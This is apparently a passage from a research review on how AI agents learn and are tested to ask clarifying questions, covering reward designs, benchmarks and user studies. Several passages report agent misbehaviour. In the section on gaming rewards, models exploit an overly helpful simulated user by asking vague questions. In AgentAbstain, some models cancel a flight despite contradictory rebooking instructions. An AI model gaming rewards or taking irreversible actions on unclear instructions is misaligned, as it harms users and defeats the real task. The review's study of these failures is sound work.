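Developers also tend to discard the disagreements between raters that would show where a question is needed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced about a fifth of the disagreements in two sets of human comparisons to underspecified prompts, where each reply suited a different reading. Standard reward models favoured one reply about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. If five raters want the endurance plan, three want the sleep programme and two want the gentle one, a model trained on the most popular choice learns only that the endurance plan is better. Language models used to judge other models' replies also favoured one reply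 when raters disagreed, and they penalised some replies for asking about an underspecified prompt.

### Judging a question by the replies it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi solve this by letting the conversation run for one more exchange before anyone rates it. Each rater answers the clarifying question, sees the reply, and judges whether it is what they wanted. In the health example, the endurance plan satisfies five of the ten raters, while the question leads to the right plan for all ten.

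They simulated the raters, using real search queries for which human annotators had found several acceptable answers. Each answer stood for one user. For every query, a model wrote six candidate questions, a simulated user replied to each, and the system counted how many users got their answer. These counts were used to form pairs of better and worse questions for direct preference optimization (DPO), an algorithm that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred response in a pair and less likely to produce the other, while keeping it close to the original model.

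The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 1,960 test queries. The F1 score measures how well the answers match what the users expected, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | 24.8 |
| Always ask, imitating example questions | 31.5 |
| The same, then single-reply ratings | 30.9 |
| The same, then ratings after one more exchange | 36.5 |

Single-reply ratings did not improve this model's questions, though they helped an older model. Some of the gain from the better ratings may be artificial. The trained model also did much better than direct answering on queries with only one meaning (42.9 against 31.2), where there was nothing to clarify. The simulated users knew the correct answer, and their replies could still have hinted at it even though Zhang, Knox and Choi removed the ones that contained it.

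A second version included a direct answer among the candidates, so that the model could also learn when to ask. This worked less well. With Llama 2, it scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for a version that asked equally often but at random. Ties went to the direct answer, which is the method's only penalty for asking. If 18 of 20 users want the endurance plan, a question that would satisfy all 20 still ranks above the direct answer, even though an agent that expects to lose 1 point by asking should act at once.

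### Rewarding the whole conversation

One extra exchange is too short for a task such as writing an essay, where a question about tone may matter only several drafts later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue:

reward = E[S − min(λ × length, 1) + I]

S is the quality of the final result, length is the amount of text in the conversation, λ sets the penalty for that length, and I is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was. E is the average over simulated continuations. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computing, so the system looks only a few exchanges ahead. Looking two exchanges ahead gave a good balance.

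In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately wrote code that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user had not asked for. The trained model first asked which options the user wanted. A language model rating only the immediate reply for helpfulness gave the code a higher score, but the reward described above was much higher for the question.

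Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on tasks involving documents, programming and mathematics, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. Training raised accuracy in mathematics from 11.0% to 16.5% and the share of programming tests passed from 9.3% to 13.0%. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised these figures to 12.5% and 11.0%.

In a user study, 201 people then wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of these three assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People using it finished 10.4% sooner than those using the original model and 15.6% sooner than those using the instructed one, which often asked needless questions. Between the sixth and ninth exchanges, ratings of the original model fell while those of the trained model rose, a difference that would not show up in ratings of single replies. Some participants still complained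 that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

The study is good evidence that this kind of training can help real people. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from clarifying questions, because the trained model also made suggestions and helped people focus on one part of the text at a time.

### Imitating questions that make a good answer more likely

A developer who has a good final answer for each user can work backwards to the questions that would lead to it. In an early version, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, combined everyday requests with invented people to make 25,500 pairs. GPT-4 saw each person's description and wrote an ideal answer g to the request t. A smaller model, which could not see the description, held ten short conversations with a simulated version of that person. The system kept the conversation s with the highest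 value of

log P(g | t, s)

which is how likely the original model would be to write the ideal answer after that conversation. It then trained the model to imitate the questions in the conversations it had kept, and repeated the process. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original's 72% of the time. With other models playing the user, the best results were 65% and 62%.

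Training on questions alone made the model forget how to answer, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on its own answers. Training it on GPT-4's ideal answers instead led it to invent details about the user, because those answers drew on facts that were not in the conversation.

Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, extended the idea to tasks with many steps, such as making breakfast in a simulated kitchen. Their method, Reflection-DPO, uses a "teacher" model that knows the person's preferences and a "student" that does not. When the two choose different actions, the student sees the teacher's choice and writes a question that might have led to it. If the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, for example, the student might ask about toppings. The system measures the question's usefulness as

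P(a | x, q) − P(a | x)

where a is the teacher's action, x is everything that has happened so far, and q is the question. If the difference is large enough, the student learns to ask the question at that point. Otherwise it learns the teacher's action, unless that action is too unlikely a choice for the student, in which case the system discards the example. The student never has to ask if it already considers the teacher's action the more likely one.

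The table shows results for simulated people who were not in the training data.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Prompted to reason before acting | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Ask before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher | 65.5% | 0 |

A student that only copied the teacher's actions satisfied 16.5% of preferences, less than one that never asked, because it had learned to act on information it did not have. Reflection-DPO avoids this but asks many more questions. It asked about seven more per task than the prompted model and satisfied 6.1 percentage points more preferences, less than one point per extra question. Only five or six preferences applied to a typical task. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not penalize asking and that the model asks more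 than it needs to.

### Rewarding the reduction in uncertainty

Expected information gain can also serve as a training reward. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small model that watches a customer-service agent and can put a question to the user after each action. During training, the system knows the user's true goal G, and scores question Q and answer A by how much they raise the model's probability for that goal:

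reward = log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)

Here x is the conversation and the agent's actions so far. The system divides both terms by the length of the goal's description so that longer descriptions do not produce larger rewards. The reward is zero if the agent asks nothing.

Suppose the health agent asks which dimension matters most, and the user answers correctly. The agent's probability for her true type rises from 0.5 to 1 if she is heart-first, from 0.3 to 1 if she is mood-first, and from 0.2 to 1 if she is mobility-first. Without the division by length, the rewards are 1, 1.74 and 2.32 bits. Their average, weighted by how common each type is, is 1.49 bits, which is the question's expected information gain. A model that trains on many users therefore learns to ask questions with high expected information gain without calculating it.

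In one case, a user wanted to exchange a pair of trainers. A question asking her to confirm what she had already said scored −0.05, while one asking how she wanted to pay scored 0.65.

Deng and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to ask questions on shopping tasks, then tested it on shopping and airline tasks. The agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions and 17.8% with the trained model's questions. The model asked 1.3 questions per task after training. Before training it asked 4.2, and they didn't help the agent. DeepSeek-V3.1, which is several hundred times larger, raised the success rate to 18.1% with 3.9 questions per task. When the training reward was instead a language model's rating of each question's quality, the success rate fell to 13.2%, below the rate with no questions.

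These gains are small, partly because most failures had causes other than missing information. The same agent succeeded only 18% of the time even when the user explained everything at the start. Averaged across this agent and four others, success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards for what to ask and when to ask. Their method, CIGAsk, scores a question by its counterfactual information gain:

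log P(y | question and reply) − log P(y | question without the reply)

where y is the correct final answer. Both terms also take into account the earlier conversation. For example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. "Could you provide more context?" only gets the user to repeat the request, so the reply adds almost nothing. "Which period are you asking about?" gets the year, which makes the right figure much more likely.

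The other reward depends on whether annotators labelled the request ambiguous. The model receives 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering it directly. For a clear request, it loses 0.3 if it asks and receives nothing if it does not. Failing to ask when the request is ambiguous therefore lowers its reward by 0.6 relative to the right choice, twice as much as asking needlessly.

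Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables and removed each reward in turn. All four versions in the table also had a reward for the quality of the final answer. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Extra rewards | Overall score | Score when it asked | Asked if ambiguous | Asked if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |
| Information gain | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
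| Ambiguity labels | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |

The labels mainly taught the model when to ask, and information gain made its questions more useful. But only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so if a model asks about 26% of the clear ones, roughly three in five of its questions are about clear requests. With the same training, Gemma 2 9B asked about far fewer clear requests (3%), while still asking about 81% of ambiguous ones.

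### What each reward teaches, and how a model can game it

All six methods can teach a model what to ask, but they differ in how well they teach it when to ask.

| Method | What it teaches about when to ask | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after one more exchange | A little, if direct answers are among the candidates | A question wins however small its benefit |
| CollabLLM | Some, through the penalty for length | It also rewards seeming engaged |
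| STaR-GATE | Nothing, because the system sets the number of questions | Any personal detail may raise the score |
| Reflection-DPO | To ask where the student would otherwise go wrong | Questions are free |
| Deng and colleagues' reward | To stay silent if a question would lower the score | An overly helpful simulated user |
| CIGAsk | To ask when a request resembles those labelled ambiguous | Someone has to supply the labels |

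A simulated user who is too helpful can teach a model to ask vague questions. In early experiments by Deng and colleagues, the simulated user revealed more of the goal in response to any vague question, and the model soon learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add. This strategy earned high rewards but did not carry over to harder cases where the agent needed a specific detail. Deng and colleagues then switched to a stricter simulated user, who answers such questions with "No, that's all" and gives details only in response to specific ones. Li and colleagues' simulated user follows similar rules and never gives more than the one detail requested.

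An unreliable simulated user causes a different problem. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. The smaller model's replies matched what the user was supposed to want in only one of the eight conversations they checked by hand, so good questions often went unrewarded. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the replies matched all eight times and the score was 0.783.

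A question can also score well because of its own wording. Reflection-DPO's formula includes the question but not the person's answer, and the student writes the question after seeing what the teacher did. "Would you like almonds?" could make adding almonds more likely just by mentioning them, even if the person would say no. CIGAsk prevents this by keeping the question in both terms, so only the reply can change the score.

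If the model learning to ask also calculates the reward, the reward for a given question changes during training. Li and colleagues found that this reduced their score to 0.607, so they calculate the reward with a fixed copy of the original model. But training remained stable when Deng and colleagues let the learning model score its own questions, so the problem may depend on the task or the algorithm.

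When questions carry little or no penalty, models ask too many. CollabLLM has a penalty for length, but after training on programming it asked a question in response to 28% of unambiguous requests in a reading test, up from 10% before. Measuring only success hides this problem. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that deducts points for extra exchanges, gave K2-Think V2 a strongly negative score even though the model succeeded relatively often.

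Simulated users also tend to know exactly what they want, so a model can learn to ask questions that a real person could not answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes training a model to ask questions about software, with a reward based on both how much the missing information affects the task and whether a user could realistically provide it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

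### Training or calculating at run time

With training, most of the computation happens before the conversation starts. CIGAsk's 7-billion-parameter model took about 22 hours to train on eight high-end chips, and it then writes a question as it would any other reply. An agent that calculates at run time repeats its calculations at every turn. For example, with five candidate questions and three possible intents, REVOIR simulates 15 exchanges before it decides whether to ask a question.

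Choudhury and colleagues' system estimates expected information gain from samples and chooses better questions as a result. Deng and colleagues call calculating it directly intractable for open-ended goals, but that is true only of an exact calculation. The practical issue is how much delay and computing are acceptable for an agent.

Calculating at run time is more flexible, because the agent can change its estimate of the burden of asking at any moment, whereas most of these trained models have one estimate built in. Developers can train a model to respond to different estimates. Li and colleagues compare CIGAsk with a method that does this. On the same base model, CIGAsk scored 0.774 and the other method 0.726, though the two tests followed different procedures.

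A trained model can also learn to make better use of the answers to its questions. Andukuri and colleagues gave the original model the conversations that their trained model had held, and had it write the final responses. GPT-4 preferred these to the original model's usual responses at most 57% of the time, compared with 72% when the trained model wrote the final responses, so better questions accounted for only part of the improvement.

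Training usually beats prompting in these studies, but most of them don't compare it with an explicit calculation. The closest to a direct comparison is in the simulated kitchen, where REVOIR satisfied more preferences than Reflection-DPO with about a fifth of the questions. But Reflection-DPO had learned in a setting with no penalty for asking, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained with a realistic penalty.

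Training seems better at teaching a model what to ask than when to ask, unless someone labels the ambiguous cases in advance. A health agent could therefore combine the two approaches, using a trained model to write candidate questions and then calculating whether the best one is worth the user's time.

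## How often current agents ask, and what it gains them

Developers' guidance, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, tells assistants to ask about unclear requests when appropriate. In tests, most agents ask too rarely and often choose the wrong questions. Much of the evidence comes from programming, because software tests can show whether the agent produced what the user wanted.

### Noticing the gap, asking and using the answer

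An agent can mishandle an underspecified request by failing to notice what is missing, asking a poor question or making poor use of the answer. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested these steps separately in *Ambig-SWE*. They had GPT-4o shorten each of 500 reports of real software problems to a summary that left out much of the detail. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions from the full report and saying it didn't know when the report did not contain the answer.

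Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents notice missing information by giving them either a summary or a full report. Mild instructions said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, while strong ones said asking was critical to success. An ideal agent would ask about every summary and never about a full report.

| Model | Summaries it did not ask about (mild) | Full reports it asked about (mild) | Summaries it did not ask about (strong) | Full reports it asked about (strong) |
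|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the instructions did not mention questions, the models almost never asked any. When strongly encouraged to ask, Llama asked about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it is about as good at programming as Claude Sonnet 4. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it may be unfair to agents that study the code before they ask.

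When another experiment required the agents to ask questions, every model solved significantly more problems than it did from the summary alone, but fewer than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89% of its success rate with full reports, while Llama reached 54%.

Asking more questions did not always help. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four, but they obtained similar amounts of information. Claude searched the code first and asked only about what it could not find. Qwen sometimes asked where a file was and then searched for it anyway. DeepSeek-V2 asked about technical details that users often would not know. A health agent could follow Claude's example by checking the user's calendar before asking which evenings she is free.

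All these models are now old, and later work suggests that newer ones can get closer to their full performance.

### Asking on the right tasks

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, gave the job of noticing gaps to a second agent. It watches what the coding agent has done so far and looks for missing information. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a guide for programmers, reports the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

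| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Shortened report, no questions | 54.8% |
| Shortened report, one agent that codes and asks | 61.2% |
| Shortened report, separate agent to notice gaps | 69.4% |
| Full report | 70.4% |

The two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of the problems, about three each time. On the problems where it asked nothing, it solved 76.9%, while the agent without questions solved 77.6%. By implication, asking raised the success rate on the remaining problems from about 44% to 66%, so the system was good at recognising when it could solve a problem without asking.

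Kimi K2.6 in the same set-up asked questions on 87% of problems, with an average of 8.7 questions, and also solved 69.4%. It solved 72.8% with full reports, so despite asking more questions, it fell further short of its full-report score than Claude did.

The separate agent also helped Claude ask sooner. With it, Claude asked 42% of its questions early in the task and 43% in the middle. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it might already have built a lot on a wrong guess.

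A later paper, *CONTRA* (2026), reports that Edwards and Schuster's method often misses necessary questions, as does simply telling a model to ask. Its own method collects a wide range of possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, this method best balanced finding necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones in agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

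A model that programs well may not ask good questions. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting it, and in which order, while CodeLlama 70B assumed an order and wrote the program. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports that performance on ClarEval's single-turn and multi-turn tests correlated only weakly, at 0.32. It also reports a baseline success rate of 8.9% with ambiguous instructions and 89.0% with clear ones. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, where a user might be happy with either sorting order.

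Real projects also change as they go. In SWE-Interact, a benchmark from Scale Labs, a simulated user starts with a vague request, reveals more requirements over time, inspects the work and adds new constraints. The best models solve about 50% of the tasks when they get all the instructions at once, but only 25% when they work with this user. Better opening questions could recover only part of that loss, because the agent also has to revise work it has already done.

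### Finding the facts that change the plan

An agent that asks many questions may still miss the few that matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. A simulated user knows what the records leave out, for example that one vehicle has to be back by 10:00.

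Because these are optimisation problems, a computer can work out how much each missing fact matters. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The cost of not knowing a fact is then:

regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

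This regret is the loss that the agent risks, even with the safest plan, if it does not ask. It resembles the value of information but measures the worst case instead of the average. If one plan is best whether or not the fact is true, the regret is zero.

In one task, the agent plans a blend of sweets. Today's price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so an agent that knows everything else doesn't need to ask about it. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so the agent should ask about that.

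Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with a "twin" that sounds just as important but makes no difference. For example, vehicle 1's deadline changes the best route, but a similar deadline for vehicle 2 does not. In the health example, the pool's Tuesday closure matters if the best plan has the user swimming that day, but the tennis court's closure does not.

The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of the twins, so they were only slightly better at finding useful facts than useless ones. The table gives the results for all four models. The first plan is the one the agent submits before any feedback, and the final plan comes after up to two revisions.

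| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Loss of first plan | Loss of final plan | Loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, so nearly all its loss came from facts it hadn't found out. It did fairly well on the easiest tasks, with a loss of 0.18. On a group of larger tasks, it asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered, and it was no more likely to uncover those facts than the twins.

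These are some of the newest models in any test of clarifying questions. However, three of the four are "Flash" versions, which developers usually build for speed, so stronger models may do better. The test is also stricter than most conversations. The simulated user answers only questions about specific things, so an agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing. A real dispatcher would probably respond by mentioning the driver's deadline.

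### Carrying on instead of asking

Search agents often keep searching when they should ask. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) wrote 211 multi-step questions in which some steps were ambiguous. On a shared set of ambiguous steps, agents that searched and then asked the user got past the step 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed straight away and 51.9% for agents that searched a lot before guessing. A long search often means the agent has found several candidates, and further searching cannot show which one the user has in mind. However, the agents chose when to ask, so part of the difference may be because they asked on easier steps.

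Warning the agents about possible ambiguity raised their average accuracy on whole questions from 28.6% to 33.7%. Some models need this warning more than others. Without it, Qwen3.6-Max asked the user only 0.07 questions per task, though about nine in ten of those questions led to progress.

The agents were often better at noticing a false statement in the request than at noticing a missing criterion, such as which ranking the user meant by "the best". Only a false statement conflicts with what the agent finds online. A goal like "healthier" is closer to the case of a missing criterion. Tao and colleagues left ambiguity about personal preferences to future work.

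Going ahead is more dangerous when an agent can change things. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair but refuse or ask on the other, because of a small change such as a missing detail in the request or a conflict between two records. An agent that always acts would get half the tasks right but no complete pairs.

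The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 59.1% of the others. Some failures would have done lasting harm. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

The ask-or-act rule implies that an agent should be more careful when its actions are hard to undo, but the models showed little sign of this. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of the tasks that only called for information. When the problem emerged partway through a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the warning sign.

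### Health assistants: symptoms and values

A health assistant can ask "Does your knee lock when you climb stairs?" or "Would you accept more knee pain for a lower risk of a heart attack?" The first question helps it predict a plan's results, and the second helps it judge how good those results would be for this person. Tests of health assistants have concentrated on the first kind of question.

In *MediQ* (2024), one language model plays a patient and another plays a medical expert. The expert starts with only part of the patient's information and decides after each exchange whether to ask for more or give an answer. Llama 3 and GPT-4 struggled to gather the information they needed. *ALFA* (2025) uses the same test to compare models that write the questions, keeping the rest of the system fixed so that differences in diagnostic accuracy reflect the quality of the questions. A diagnosis is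 right or wrong regardless of what the patient values, so neither test measures whether an assistant has learned those values, such as how much the patient cares about sleep.

*HealthBench* covers a wider range of conversations, with 5,000 in total and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians. One of its themes is whether the assistant seeks the context it needs. Physicians are well placed to judge which symptoms an assistant should ask about, but the low agreement between doctors' and patients' priorities suggests that they are less reliable judges of what a patient values.

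The best evidence from people with their own health problems comes from a Google study, *Towards Better Health Conversations*. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 people as they discussed a health concern with an AI assistant. One version asked at least four questions before answering. Participants valued being asked, even when they had to wait several turns for the answer.

Another 130 people then tried both Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version that Sayres and colleagues had trained to ask for context, without knowing which was which. They found the trained version more helpful, more relevant and better suited to their situation. Its screen showed questions on one side and the best answer so far on the other, so people could get help while still answering questions. The health agent could likewise show a draft plan that changes as the user answers.

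The comparison measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether they ended up healthier or made better choices. It also excluded questions about mental health, so it provides little evidence about users like the one who puts mood first. Many of the interviews were about the causes of symptoms. Others were about treating or managing a known condition, where a person's values matter more, but the study was not designed to measure whether the assistant had learned those values.

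The prenatal testing program is still closer to the health example than any of these assistants, because it asked how to weigh outcomes against each other. However, its test used recorded answers.

### How many questions people will answer

People may tolerate more questions than developers fear, at least when the questions are short. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people answered an average of 11.4 questions to help a system find each product, and half later said they would be willing to answer between six and ten. These were crowd workers who had agreed to take part, so ordinary shoppers would probably give up sooner.

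Questions can also help people to think. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that asks its users about design decisions. Its users made about three times as many decisions as people using Claude Code, and one said that without the questions they would have missed at least five of their decisions. But four participants found some questions irrelevant, and one of the four complained that questions were sometimes too detailed and sometimes too obvious. Making more decisions is useful only if they affect the result, and an assistant could also score well on this measure by asking about trivial details.

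Neither study shows how often people in daily life abandon an assistant because it asks too many questions. A health agent would need that information to decide how heavily to penalize each question, since a user who gives up loses the benefit of the whole plan.

### People check less after they have answered

Questions also affect how carefully people read what comes next. In the *Is That Clear?* experiment, 180 people each considered an assistant's advice on three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. For each person, one piece of advice met all the stated requirements and the other two each broke one. For example, one user needed a lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether she wanted to install it herself and followed her answer, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks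 to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the advice | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct advice accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty advice accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they were also more likely to accept mistaken advice, especially when the mistake was close to what the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of the advice with such a mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was about something else.

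The advice in the two-question group also matched people's stated preferences, which probably explains part of the higher acceptance, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of being asked. People in that group were less likely to say afterwards that they had noticed the specific mistake (40% compared with 50%), but this difference could be due to chance.

This matters for an agent that asks one question and relies on the user to correct anything else. Suppose the health agent asks whether she prefers yoga or meditation for her sleep, then books a yoga class at six in the morning, although she had ruled out early sessions. Because the plan includes the yoga she chose, she may not check the time. The agent should therefore check its plan against everything she has already said before showing it to her.

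### Real people are harder to learn from than simulated ones

Language models play the user in most of these tests, and they are often unusually helpful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studies when agents should ask during long tasks. In part of its test, information is removed from the instructions and the agent is told that something may be missing. If the agent asks, the simulated user provides exactly the text that was removed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

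Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the user in 79 sessions covering 22 of their planning tasks, and compared them with a language model that had only the facts and the rules for answering. The same agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did the planning in both cases.

| | Real people | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| First plans nobody could carry out | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Final plans nobody could carry out | 7.6% | 6.1% |
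| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% |

The agent's first plans were better with real people, so simulated users do not make every part of the task easier. The largest difference came after a wrong plan, when the simulated user nearly always explained what was wrong, while people often just rejected the plan or gave a hint. Tang and colleagues then built a simulated user that follows the patterns in the human replies. It left out the fact needed to correct the plan 48% of the time, much closer to the human rate.

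The participants were not scheduling experts, and they read the missing facts from notes. A health user may find it even harder to explain a rejection, because she has no notes on why a plan feels wrong.

This weakens the case for acting first and waiting for a correction. Suppose the health agent drafts an endurance plan and the user replies only "No, not that." The agent can rule out the heart-first type, but neither of the other two. If it switches to the sleep programme without asking, the user gets 6.50 points on average, compared with 7.94 if she had explained what she wanted.

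If 43% of users who reject the draft give no reason, the average loss across all users is 0.5 × 0.43 × 1.44, or about 0.31 points. Adding the earlier 0.25 points for the trouble of correcting a draft brings the average loss from acting first to 0.56 points. That is still less than the 1 point lost by asking a question first, but the advantage has shrunk from 0.75 to 0.44 points. The agent can do better by asking a question when a user just says "no". Asking whether sleep or pain matters more would recover the 1.44 points.
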